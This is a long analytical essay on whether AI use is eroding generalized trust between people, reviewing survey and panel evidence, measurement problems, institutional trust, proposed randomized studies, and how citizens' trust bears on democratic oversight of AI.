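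This turnover could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. Suppose that each year young adults with a trust level of 26% replace 1.5% of the population, a group with a trust level of 44%. The national trust level then falls by 0.015 × 18, or about 0.27 percentage points a year, without anyone changing their mind. The actual decline is probably smaller, because some people may become more trusting as they age.

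Outside the United States, trust has often risen. Silver and colleagues cite World Values Survey data showing increases of around 10 points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) gives figures for 12 countries where Pew had asked the same question in 2020.

| Country | Most people can be trusted, 2020 | 2025 | Change in points |
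|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 59% | 72% | +13 |
| Sweden | 71% | 83% | +12 |
| Netherlands | 74% | 79% | +5 |
| South Korea | 57% | 62% | +5 |
| Spain | 53% | 57% | +4 |
| Canada | 71% | 73% | +2 |
| United States | 53% | 55% | +2 |
| Japan | 64% | 65% | +1 |
| Australia | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| Italy | 43% | 43% | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 64% | −3 |
| France | 50% | 44% | −6 |

With about 1,000 respondents at each date, a change of less than roughly 4 points could be due to chance. Larger changes may reflect conditions at the time of each survey, since lasting attitudes rarely change quickly. In a single year, the share of Indonesians who trusted most people rose from 41% to 53%, and the share of Hungarians from 37% to 46%. The 2020 figures also date from the first months of the pandemic, an unusual time to ask people about strangers.

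The table is good evidence against the claim that AI had already caused a general collapse of trust by early 2025. It cannot rule out an effect of a few points, because nobody knows what the figures would have been without AI. German trust, for example, might have risen by 15 points instead of 13. Few people at the time of the interviews had an AI agent that could deal with strangers for them, so the table is poor evidence about that use of AI, which is the one that most worries followers of Yamagishi.

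Some newer surveys show declines. *Australians less likely to trust each other than at any time* (Australian National University, 2026) reports that a June 2026 poll of more than 3,500 adults found trust between people at its lowest level this decade. *Level of trust in most people down, figures show* (Meath Chronicle, 2026) cites official Irish figures showing a fall between 2023 and 2025. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which 51% of Americans trusted the public's judgement in a democracy, down from 54% in 2024. The Gallup question is about voters' judgement, though, and someone can think their neighbours vote foolishly and still trust them in other ways.

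These falls coincide with the spread of AI, but other events in those years could also explain them. In Gallup's poll, trust had been below 60% since 2018, well before chatbots were widely used.

### How many people change their minds

National averages can change little even when many people change their answers. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, a quarter of the 4,451 Americans in its panel changed their answer about trust between 2020 and 2025, but the changes mostly cancelled out and the overall level of trust rose by 3 points.

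AI could have made hundreds of these people less trusting without changing the average, if something else made as many others more trusting. People who said before the pandemic that they did not live comfortably were more likely to lose trust, even after the researchers adjusted for education and other characteristics.

Some of the changes are probably not real. Suppose nobody's view changes, but at each interview people have a 10% chance of giving an answer that doesn't match their view. The share who appear to change is then 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. Two interviews aren't enough to tell these errors from lasting changes, so it is better to interview people at least three times.

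### What the question measures

Within about a year, Pew found in one survey that 34% of Americans trusted most people and in another that 55% did. The difference comes mainly from the wording. The standard question offers "you can't be too careful" as the alternative to trusting most people, while Pew's international survey, which produced the 55% figure, offers the much harsher "most people can't be trusted".

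*Rethinking the Classic Social Trust Question Wording* (Brown and Horowitz, 2019) describes a 2018 survey experiment in which Pew randomly assigned each of 6,251 American adults one of five questions. The researchers also checked how closely the answers matched people's trust in their neighbours.

| Question | Share who trust | Correlation with trust in neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Can be trusted, or can't be too careful | 36% | 0.17 |
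| Can be trusted, or cannot be trusted | 57% | 0.11 |
| Can or cannot be trusted "to do the right thing" | 57% | 0.29 |
| How far one trusts most people, with four possible answers | 62% chose one of the top two | 0.28 |
| Scale from 0 to 10 | 54% chose 6 or more | 0.21 |

Brown and Horowitz suspect that the standard question mixes trust with caution. Men were 11 points more trusting than women on that question, but only 1 point more trusting when the alternative was that most people cannot be trusted. Many women may think most people are decent and still be careful with strangers. But Pew Research Center later found women less trusting on both questions. The wording that avoids caution also had the weakest link to trust in neighbours, so it is not clearly a better measure.

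The distinction matters for AI because AI can make people more careful without making them think worse of others. Someone who hears about voice-cloning scams may start calling relatives back before sending money. She could reasonably switch her answer to "you can't be too careful" while still believing that nearly everyone is honest. The standard question would record a fall in trust, and the other wording might record none.

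Survey method can also affect the results. In March 2020, 53% of Americans in a mainly online survey said most people can be trusted, compared with 58% in a telephone survey that summer. Some of that gap may reflect the months between the surveys, but people may also give a more generous answer to a live interviewer. The General Social Survey moved from mostly face-to-face interviews to mostly online ones after 2018, and Pew's researchers did not report its 2021 result because they doubted it was comparable. The change interrupted the longest American record of trust just before chatbots arrived. On the three questions Pew asked the same way, trust has been roughly flat since 2018.

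Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, argue that the usual measures of trust favour Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. These measures cover trust in unspecified strangers, without safeguards, which is how Americans and northern Europeans often think of trust. People elsewhere may rely on one another just as much, but through families, long acquaintance and mutual obligation. Lin and Gelfand think it wrong to call such societies low in trust.

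They tested the idea with five international datasets, three from surveys and two from games. On average, trust was slightly higher in countries culturally closer to the United States, with a correlation of 0.16. Trust correlated more strongly with the quality of a country's institutions, at 0.37 on average and 0.70 for the World Values Survey question.

These correlations are weak evidence of bias. If fair courts and honest officials make people trust strangers, an unbiased measure would show the same pattern. A correlation of 0.16 also accounts for less than 3% of the variation between countries. Lin and Gelfand argue more persuasively that the question leaves out something close to what Yamagishi called assurance. An earlier study of 51 countries by Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel supports part of their case. In most countries, people took "most people" to mean mainly those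 outside their own circle, but they understood the phrase more narrowly in Confucian countries such as China and more broadly in rich ones.

Even how countries rank can depend on the survey. Yamagishi found Americans more trusting than Japanese people in 1994, but in Pew's 2025 survey 65% of Japanese and 55% of American adults trusted most people. Attitudes may have changed in 30 years, or the two surveys' questions may measure different things.

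### Parliaments and police

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether confidence in institutions is in crisis or only goes up and down. Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the dispute in *A crisis of political trust?* by combining 3,377 surveys from 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. They separated representative institutions (parliaments, governments and parties) from those that carry out the rules, such as the police, courts and civil service.

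People in democracies have lost trust in representative institutions. By one estimate, the share who trust parliament fell by about 8 percentage points between 1990 and 2019, and the share who trust the government fell by about 7. Over the same years, trust in the police rose by about 13 points and trust in the civil service by about 5, while trust in the legal system showed no clear global trend. Another method gave a fall of 18 points for parliament, so the decline is better established than its size.

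The global figures combine countries with very different trends. Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies, including the United States, France, Brazil and South Korea. It rose in six, including Denmark, Sweden and New Zealand, and most countries showed no clear trend. In Latin America, trust in several institutions rose until the early 2010s and then dropped steeply.

*Social Cohesion and the Social Contract in Uncertain Times* (Justino and Samarin, 2024) describes a sharp worldwide decline in institutional trust and a mixed record for trust between people. The findings of Valgarðsson and colleagues suggest that "institutional trust" is too broad a term for what has declined. Many citizens may therefore doubt the legislators who write AI rules but have more confidence in the officials who apply them.

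Valgarðsson and colleagues' data end in 2019, so chatbots can't have caused any of these changes. Since then, at least in the United States, trust has depended heavily on who is in office. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. An AI scandal in a government agency would have to be enormous to affect trust as much as the change of president apparently did.

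### Does trust in institutions create trust in people?

Rothstein and Stolle's theory implies that AI in public services could change how much people trust strangers, but only if trust in institutions affects trust in other people. The two kinds of trust are correlated. This could be because fair institutions make people trust each other, because trusting people build better institutions or judge them more kindly, or because some people are optimistic about both. *A Blessing and a Curse?*, a study of many countries between 1980 and 2009, warns that surveys taken at a single moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

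Sønderskov and Dinesen (2014) showed that Danes' trust in other people rose over the three decades to 2009, which is hard to explain if trust is a fixed part of a culture. They attributed the rise to new generations, more education, better state institutions and growing trust in those institutions.

In later work, they used two Danish surveys that each interviewed the same people several times. One survey did so in 1990, 1999 and 2008. They first tested whether, among people who started with the same trust in strangers, those who trusted institutions more went on to trust strangers more by the next interview. Then they compared each person only with themselves, to see whether their trust in strangers rose when their trust in institutions did. The second method removes the influence of anything about a person that stays constant, such as genes or upbringing.

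Both methods suggested that trust in institutions affects trust in people. The researchers measured institutional trust on a 0-to-1 scale, and the middle half of respondents fell between about 0.6 and 0.8. In the longer survey, moving from the bottom to the top of that range raised the chance of trusting most people at the next interview by about 6 percentage points. In the other survey, the same increase raised trust in people by 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale. Trust in people had a weaker effect on trust in institutions, often too small to distinguish from zero.

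The estimates are careful but not conclusive. Both panels lost more than half of their original participants. An event between interviews, such as falling victim to a crime, could lower both kinds of trust and make one look like the cause of the other. The researchers also combined trust in the police, courts, parliament and the public sector or politicians into one score, so their results do not show which institution matters.

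Parliaments have fared very differently from the police and civil service. Over the past 30 years, trust between people rose in the UK and Canada, even though trust in government declined there. If trust in parliament were the main influence, trust between people should have fallen in many democracies. Its rise makes more sense if the police and civil service matter more, as Rothstein and Stolle hold. In that case, an unfair algorithm in a benefits office would be more dangerous to generalized trust than an unpopular parliament.

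The Swedish study *Close (Causally Connected) Cousins?* (2022) comes closer to settling the direction of causation. It used a panel of people interviewed up to 20 times and found that political trust had a fairly strong effect on trust in people, with little sign of the reverse. Panels from the Netherlands and Switzerland, and the American panel that Mewes and colleagues used, also support an effect of institutions on trust in people. In Chile, where trust is much lower than in Scandinavia, researchers found effects in both directions.

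Germany is an exception. *Who do you trust?* followed 4,120 adults there for almost 20 years and found that trust in institutions and trust in people were related at any one time, but changes in one had little or no connection with later changes in the other. The interviews were years apart, so the study might have missed an effect that fades within months, though such a brief effect would also be less worrying.

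Experiments can avoid the problem of causal direction. Lin and Gelfand describe one in which Andrea Martinangeli and colleagues put participants under simulated institutions of different quality. Participants whose institutions deterred corruption sent more to strangers in a later trust game. Kuwabara, however, found that people who had relied on strong contracts trusted strangers less afterwards. Perhaps an honest institution encourages people to expect honesty, while a contract on each deal lets them attribute honest behavior to the contract. Nobody has shown whether an AI system would be more like the institution or the contract.

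### People who move

Migration changes the institutions around a person but not their upbringing. If institutions shape trust, people should become more trusting after moving from a badly governed country to a well-governed one, and less trusting after moving the other way.

In *Do Institutions or Culture Determine the Level of Social Trust?*, Nannestad, Svendsen and colleagues studied migrants to Denmark from several non-Western countries. They reasoned that if culture determined trust, groups from different cultures would still have different levels of it after moving to Denmark. They concluded that institutions mattered and culture did not.

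Trust changed much less among Swedes who moved abroad. Bergh and Öhrvall (2018), in *A Sticky Trait*, surveyed 2,668 of them and found that those in countries with more corruption and weaker law were less trusting the longer they had stayed. But the effect was small, and it came from people who had moved at 30 or younger. Those who had moved later kept their high trust even where institutions were bad.

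The two studies are compatible if good institutions build trust more easily than bad ones destroy it, or if trust becomes harder to change with age. But people choose whether to move, where to go, and whether to stay. A Swede who comes to distrust people in a corrupt country may go home and drop out of the sample. Expatriates with a foreign employer may also have little to do with local officials.

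*Socialized to (Dis)trust?* compared Dutch adolescents with Dutch adults from 2018 to 2022 and found that adolescents were still revising their trust in politics, while adults' trust was largely stable. The study measured institutional trust, but the Swiss findings on youth unemployment suggest that trust in people may also be easier to damage early in life. If so, AI could change generalized trust for decades while surveys of adults showed almost nothing at first.

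### A survey that could detect an effect of AI

A better survey would include teenagers and interview the same people at least three times, using the same method each time. The Swiss Household Panel, which Saaranen used, already includes people from the year they turn 14. The new survey would ask more than one question about trust, so that growing caution is not mistaken for distrust. It would also need to ask how many dealings with strangers an AI had handled for the respondent, since using a chatbot only to plan meals does not replace contact with strangers. Questions about the police, courts and officials would help show whether any change in trust came from dealings with strangers or with the state.

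Such a panel would still compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not, which can be misleading. Educated people are more trusting in most surveys, but when *Education and Social Trust* compared identical twins with different amounts of schooling, the estimated effect of education was close to zero. People who hand their affairs to an AI agent may likewise differ from others in ways that no questionnaire records.

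Researchers could avoid this by offering a free AI agent to a random half of the panel. Suppose that using the agent for two years lowered the share who trust most people from 55% to 52%. The study would need about 4,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Asking everyone about trust beforehand and adjusting for their answers would reduce this number. In Pew's American panel, the correlation between people's answers five years apart works out to about 0.5, and a correlation of that size would cut the required number by a quarter, to about 3,250 per group.

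Many people would ignore the offer, though, and some in the other group would start using an agent anyway. If the offer raised the share using an agent by only 50 percentage points, the difference in trust between the groups would shrink to 1.5 points, and the study would need four times as many people, or about 13,000 in each group. Such a sample is large but not unrealistic, since Pew's 2023–24 poll had 36,908 respondents.

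If AI agents make everybody suspicious of everybody else's messages, a study that offers agents to random individuals will miss the harm, because trust will fall both among people who were offered an agent and among those who weren't. To detect it, researchers would have to offer agents to whole towns at random and also interview residents who never used one. A company planning to introduce an agent region by region could make such a study much cheaper by choosing the order at random and letting researchers ask about trust before the agent launched anywhere.

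## Surveys that ask about AI and about other people

Nobody has yet run a study of that size, so most of what researchers know about how AI relates to trust in people comes from opinion polls. Pollsters can ask what people expect AI to do to human relationships, how far they trust AI, or how far they trust one another. The same person can expect AI to weaken human relationships, consult a chatbot every day, and trust strangers as much as ever, but news reports often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

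### What people expect AI to do

In the poll by Rainie and Anderson, 69% of American adults said AI would weaken bonds between people, 33% of them "a lot". Fifty-five percent were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, and 15% were confident. Half doubted that most people would use AI appropriately.

These answers are forecasts. They show that Americans are worried, but not whether any friendship has weakened or whether anyone trusts strangers less.

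AI users were far more positive about its effects on themselves. Among users in the poll, 18% said AI had improved their social skills and 9% said it had worsened them. For critical thinking, 42% said it had improved theirs and 8% said it had worsened it. Many Americans therefore expect AI to damage other people's critical thinking, while far more users think it has improved their own than think it has worsened it. Users may overrate themselves, or people may underrate others. But 39% of users also said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers.

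The 55% figure comes closer to measuring trust than the 69% figure, because it measures opinions about other people. But like Gallup's question about voters' judgement, it concerns their competence, not their honesty. A single poll also cannot show that confidence has fallen, since many people might have given the same gloomy answer about television in 1990.

### Who asks AI instead of a person

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, Britain and the United States. One of its authors summarizes the results in Simon (2026), *AI is becoming an information gateway*. In the six countries with earlier data, 51% of people now use a chatbot or similar system every week. About 20% use AI for advice and 9% for news, up from 3% in 2024. Users tend to be younger, richer and more educated than other people, according to fg-zettelkasten's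 research notes on the survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026).

Far fewer people use AI agents. Across the nine countries, 67% had not used one in the past week, and only 14% had used one for a real task. By late summer 2026, then, few people can have been regularly using software to deal with strangers, so surveys still provide little evidence about that use of AI.

It is also unclear how often AI takes the place of a person. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they use news sites less and search engines less still. Someone who asks a chatbot for a train time instead of searching Google loses no human contact. AI is more likely to replace people as a source of personal advice. *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (Christian Daily International, 2026) describes a British poll in which more than half of the adults who had asked AI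 for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. But people with unhelpful families are probably more likely to ask AI, so the result may not apply to everyone else.

The best evidence on substitution comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services.

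| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the study | −0.10 (p = 0.03) |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 (p = 0.02) |
| Interactions in person | +0.18 (p = 0.02) |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 (p = 0.02) |
| Daily time spent socializing | +0.13 (p = 0.08) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (p = 0.58) |

The effects are small, but they suggest that even practical uses of AI replace some time with other people. The gap in time spent socializing also widened over the two weeks. When Zhao and colleagues asked the people who had given up AI how their social lives had changed, about 8% described turning to others for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention in conversation, and 42% noticed little or no change.

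These results call for caution because about 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone also knew which group they were in, and people who would not give up AI for $40 a week could not take part. The reported outcomes do not include trust in strangers. Participants mainly asked friends, relatives and colleagues for help, and asking people they already know does not teach them whether most people can be trusted. The experiment therefore supports the first link, that AI changes people's dealings with one another, but leaves the second open.

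### Comparing trust in chatbots with trust in people

Some polls compare trust in AI with trust in people, usually politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* draws on several rounds of a 2025 international survey, each with about 1,000 people. Participants trusted chatbots to act in their interests more than they trusted elected representatives or faith and community leaders. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher. Participants trusted the companies behind the chatbots less than the chatbots themselves.

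The best-known figure from this research is 58%, but accounts differ on what it measures. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58% trust their chatbot and 28% trust elected officials. If the second version is right, between 30% and 58% trust the chatbot but not the officials, depending on how many trust both. The organizers collected the answers through a system that uses AI, which may have deterred people who dislike AI.

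A low trust score for politicians is not evidence of how much people trust strangers. Trust in parliaments had also been falling in many democracies for decades before people could compare them with chatbots.

Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports a 2025 international poll in which 54% trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, and 45% trusted other people not to. This measure is still narrower than generalized trust, because someone can think most people are prejudiced and also expect them to hand in a lost wallet.

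More importantly, two averages cannot show how trust in AI and trust in people are related. The published percentages would be the same if everyone who trusts people also trusts AI and another 9% trust only AI, in which case the two kinds of trust go together. They would also be the same if 54% trust only AI, 45% trust only people, and about 1% trust neither, in which case the two are nearly perfect opposites.

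Trust in AI also varies with its use. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 American adults read about recent advances in language, medicine and dating. Half read about advances in AI and half about other scientific findings. People trusted the AI advances less, and the gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating, where the AI text was about companion chatbots such as Replika. The AI and non-AI texts also differed in other ways, so some of the gap may reflect the particular examples. Still, someone who trusts a medical AI system may not welcome AI into their personal relationships.

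### Does distrust lead people to AI?

To find out whether trust in AI and trust in people are linked, researchers have to ask the same individuals about both. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) did this in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, with 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university, 45 of them women. The students first rated their trust in priests, peers, adults and AI. They then read 30 short scenarios and chose whether to ask an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest for guidance in each. One scenario was about finding the year the light bulb was invented, and another was about wanting revenge on someone.

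Students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. They mostly took factual questions to AI and personal or moral ones to people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas then trained a model that combines many small decision trees to predict who would choose AI in three scenarios where it was the most popular choice. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI. The researchers call this "deferred trust", meaning that people who distrust other people rely on AI instead.

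The link between trust in adults and choosing AI is weak. In the scenario where trust had the most influence on the model's prediction, it moved that prediction across a range of about 0.5. If the model used the usual log-odds scale, this changes the odds of choosing AI by a factor of about 1.6. The models also predicted poorly. Given one student who chose AI and one who did not, they ranked the pair correctly 54% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate model of which students belonged to the group that favoured AI overall did better, at 74%.

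The study's accuracy figures imply that roughly four in five students chose AI in each of the three scenarios. So only about ten or eleven students in each scenario did not choose AI, which is far too few to separate the influence of trust from that of age, income and the other variables in the model.

The forced choice causes another problem, because a student who trusts adults a great deal will often pick an adult and so cannot pick AI. That alone would produce a negative link between trusting people and choosing AI, even if the student thought highly of both. Nikolova and Angrisani cite work by Montag, Becker and Li that asked about each separately and found a small to moderate overlap between trust in humans and trust in AI. This suggests that people who trust others may be slightly more inclined to trust AI too.

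The Colombian evidence is weak, but the idea that distrust leads people to use AI deserves to be taken seriously. It reverses the usual worry, which is that using AI makes people trust each other less. If distrustful people are more likely to turn to AI, a survey will find that AI users are less trusting even when AI has done them no harm.

AI users can be less trusting than non-users even if AI has not changed anyone's trust. In a hypothetical town of 1,000, 400 people think most people can be trusted and 600 do not. Forty percent of the trusting people and 50% of the others use AI for advice, and it changes nobody's mind. Of the 460 AI users, 160 (35%) are trusting, compared with 240 (44%) of the 540 non-users. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI users are nine or ten points less trusting than their neighbours, and most readers would wrongly conclude that AI had made people less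 trusting.

Yamagishi found that people with little general trust stick to partners they know, which gives some reason to expect that distrustful people will turn to AI. A chatbot is a safe partner in a similar way, since it won't gossip, take offence or ask for a favour in return. If people who avoid strangers also stop learning whom to trust, as Yamagishi argued, the effect could run both ways, with distrust leading people to AI and reliance on AI keeping them distrustful.

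But most people do not give distrust as their reason for using AI. In Simon's account of the Reuters survey, 64% said they used AI because it was faster and easier, and 56% liked being able to converse with it. Only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. People may not know their own motives, and "easier" can include avoiding an awkward conversation with a neighbour. Even so, impatience fits these figures better than distrust of other people does.

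A simple comparison of users and non-users could make AI look harmful or beneficial when it is neither, because the two groups also differ in other ways. Users are more educated and better paid, as trusting people tend to be, but they are also younger, and young Americans are less trusting than older ones.

The direction of causation also matters for policy. If AI lowers trust, a government might reasonably limit some uses of it. If distrust leads people to use AI, taking a chatbot away from someone who is lonely and suspicious leaves them just as suspicious and with one fewer source of advice.

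### Following the same people over time

Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, can help establish whether AI use or a change in trust came first. There appears to be no published panel from 2025 or 2026 that tracks both AI use and generalized trust. Panels of AI users have mostly studied loneliness and well-being. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, for example, followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months to see how different uses of ChatGPT related to well-being and whether loneliness explained the connection.

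*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. The kind of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned to people made no clear difference to how they fared, but those who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. People who came to see the chatbot as a friend also reported slightly less socializing at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had socialized at the start. Voluntary use is hard to interpret because heavy use may have harmed these people, or people whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more.

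Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute are planning a better test, a months-long randomized trial of whether using language models changes how people perceive and evaluate others. They suggest that people may come to value others less if AI seems more knowledgeable or better at responding to emotion. If the trial includes the standard trust question, it could test the second link directly.

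A simpler study could test sooner whether distrust leads people to use AI, rather than the other way around. More than 4,000 Americans in Pew's panel answered the trust question in March 2020, over two years before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots cannot have influenced their answers. Pew could now ask the same people how often they go to AI for advice. If the least trusting in 2020 have become the heaviest users, even compared with others of the same age and education, distrust came first for at least some of them.

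## Whether oversight of AI depends on citizens trusting one another

Experiments and surveys have not yet settled whether AI makes people less willing to trust strangers. Such a loss of trust would weaken the oversight of AI only if oversight depends on citizens trusting one another. An inspector who tests a model for dangerous abilities does not need citizens to trust one another, but legislators had to create the inspector's job, and they may have done so only because many strangers pressed for it together.

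Oversight of AI could depend on trust in four ways. People who want rules for AI have to join with others they don't know. When someone reports wrongdoing, other people have to believe the report. Since few citizens can examine an AI model themselves, most rely on regulators, auditors and journalists to do it. And people who lose a political fight over AI have to accept the result, or at least oppose it lawfully.

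### The case for worrying

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI systems, even when people use them as intended, weaken the institutions that democracy depends on, such as courts, universities and the press. They say that people lose the skills they hand over to AI, that officials accept a machine's answer where they used to argue with one another, and that people who deal with software deal less with each other.

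The last of these involves generalized trust. Hartzog and Silbey draw on Putnam to argue that democracy depends on strangers doing each other favours. A chatbot cannot pass a favour on, and a shopper who uses an AI agent to buy groceries no longer talks to the grocer. Hartzog and Silbey accept that AI can help people "churn out grievances", but argue that solving a political problem takes people who are used to working together.

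Each step in this argument is plausible, but other evidence supports only some of them. The study of British broadband found that people took part in fewer organizations but did not detectably trust each other less. Hartzog and Silbey also cite a study of "workslop", AI output that makes more work for the colleague who receives it. In that study, 42% of recipients came to see the sender as less trustworthy, but the sender was a particular colleague who had done poor work.

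Hartzog and Silbey are more persuasive about courage. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of American missiles, judged it false and did not pass it on. Software has no job or reputation to risk, so they doubt that it will challenge a superior's decision as a person might. An agency that replaces its clerks with AI may also have fewer employees who could notice an abuse and report it. Oversight would then suffer even if citizens trusted one another as much as before. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, praises the article's focus on institutions but adds that even readers who dislike AI may disagree with much of the article.

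AI agents could help citizens organize as well as isolate them. An agent could read a draft regulation, find other people it would affect and help them agree on a response with fewer meetings. But if the agents also decide what the group wants, the result may be a joint statement that no member feels bound to defend. People also have less reason to join an online debate if any participant could be a machine.

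*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop in which citizens make demands, institutions turn them into decisions and explain the results, and citizens respond. It identifies seven ways AI could break this loop. For example, officials who ask for comments on a proposed rule may face the same problem as readers of AI-written petitions. A long, well-argued letter no longer shows that the writer cares, even if every letter comes from a real citizen.

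None of the seven is a fall in trust between strangers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that AI could weaken the institutions that have to decide what counts as safe AI and hold developers to that standard. If they are right, a country could lose much of its ability to oversee AI even while its citizens still trusted one another.

### Campaigns

Suppose ten tenants are considering signing a public complaint about their landlord's chatbot. Nobody wants to be the only one to annoy the landlord, so most wait to see whether others sign. In Granovetter's 1978 model, each person joins once enough others have. If one tenant will sign regardless, another after one signature, another after two, and so on up to a tenant who waits for nine, all ten end up signing.

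If the tenant who needed one signature starts to trust the neighbours a little less and waits for two, the complaint stops at one signature, because nobody else will sign after only one person has. An eleventh tenant willing to sign without waiting for others would be enough to keep it going.

The earlier estimate that lower trust might reduce attendance at public meetings by 0.4 percentage points assumed that people decide independently. If they instead wait for others to act, a small loss of trust could ruin a campaign or make no difference, depending on how many people are willing to go first. Tenants' unions and consumer groups pay staff to go first, so their members need some confidence in an organization they know and less in strangers.

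Surveys give little reason to expect trust to have a large effect on most civic activity. The link with local civic work noted earlier was modest, and Silver and colleagues found that trusting Americans were only a little more likely to give to charity. Distrust also moves people to act. Tenants sign a complaint because they distrust the landlord, but they need to trust the other tenants enough to expect them to sign too.

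Supporters of federal AI rules in the United States still have to win that kind of cooperation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law yet, and supporters will probably need votes from both parties, including from people who disagree with them about almost everything else.

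### Witnesses

People inside an AI company often learn of a danger long before anyone outside. The public will not know the employee who reports it, so trust in strangers could affect whether people believe the report. How much that trust matters depends on what other evidence there is.

Suppose a trusting reader thinks 80% of people who make such accusations are right, and a distrustful one thinks 40% are. Then a memo comes to light that is 20 times as likely to turn up if the accusation is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each reader should multiply their odds that the accusation is true by 20. Both should then be almost sure it is true, the trusting reader at 99% and the distrustful one at 93%.

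If anybody can forge a convincing memo with AI, a memo is much weaker evidence. If it is now only three times as likely to turn up when the accusation is true as when it is false, the trusting reader should be 92% confident in the accusation and the distrustful one only 67%. So AI could make generalized trust more important to oversight, even without lowering it, because people who can't rely on documents have to fall back on their opinion of strangers.

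AI does not take away one reason that even a wary listener has to believe whistleblowers. Hartzog and Silbey stress that whistleblowers risk their livelihoods, and few people would give up a good salary to tell a lie.

The public also need not be the first to believe a witness. A regulator that can demand a company's records only has to think the report is worth checking, and a journalist can look for a second source. But the witness needs institutional trust, which here means expecting that somebody will act on the report and that the law will protect people who make one. An employee who lacks that trust may say nothing, even if the public would have believed the story.

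### Distrust as a democratic tool

Many political theorists would not be alarmed by a public that distrusts AI companies and the officials who supervise them. In *Democracy and Trust* (1999), Warren observes that liberal democracy grew out of distrust of political and religious authorities. Trusting someone means giving them discretion, but elections, free speech and the separation of powers all limit discretion or let people challenge its use. His chapter in that book, *Democratic theory and trust*, adds that new democratic institutions usually involve new ways of monitoring the powerful. *Liberal distrust* (Hardin, 2002) likewise describes the American constitution as designed mainly to restrict government.

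Hardin also thought it made little sense for citizens to trust a government. As Warren explains the argument, people can trust someone only if they know something about that person's motives, and nobody knows the motives of thousands of officials. Citizens can still find a government predictable and depend on it. On this view, falling trust in government may mean that people have become more realistic.

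The European Union's AI Act is an example of distrust built into law. Since August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover. These powers would be unnecessary if companies could be relied on to describe their models accurately. Once the powers exist, inspectors can use them whether or not Europeans trust one another.

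But most people lack the time and knowledge for constant suspicion. Warren argues that well-founded trust in some institutions lets citizens concentrate on those they have good reason to distrust. A tenant who trusts the food inspectors, for example, has more time to check what the landlord's chatbot says. *Vigilance and Confidence* finds a similar position in the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who recommended steady distrust of public authorities in general, but trust in those that prove they deserve it.

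Two later books also treat accurate trust as the goal. In *A Question of Trust* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should aim to place their trust well, not simply to trust more, and that they need ways to check what others tell them. The political scientist Pippa Norris argued in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) that trusting an institution that performs badly is as much a mistake as distrusting one that performs well.

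In *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, Warren and Gastil observe that modern democracies have long relied on people who decide on others' behalf, but often do little to help citizens choose whom to trust. They consider whether minipublics, small groups of ordinary citizens who study an issue together, could provide that help. A panel of residents might question an AI company and its auditor for several days and then publish its opinion. A reader who could not follow the audit might accept the panel's view because its members had no commercial interest in the outcome. That reader would be trusting strangers, so generalized trust might help even with highly technical oversight.

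Other theorists take a lack of trust more seriously. According to Warren, Claus Offe argued that many states are too weak to enforce all their policies and depend on citizens to cooperate voluntarily. *Rethinking political distrust* reports that researchers still disagree about whether citizens' distrust of government threatens democracy or protects it.

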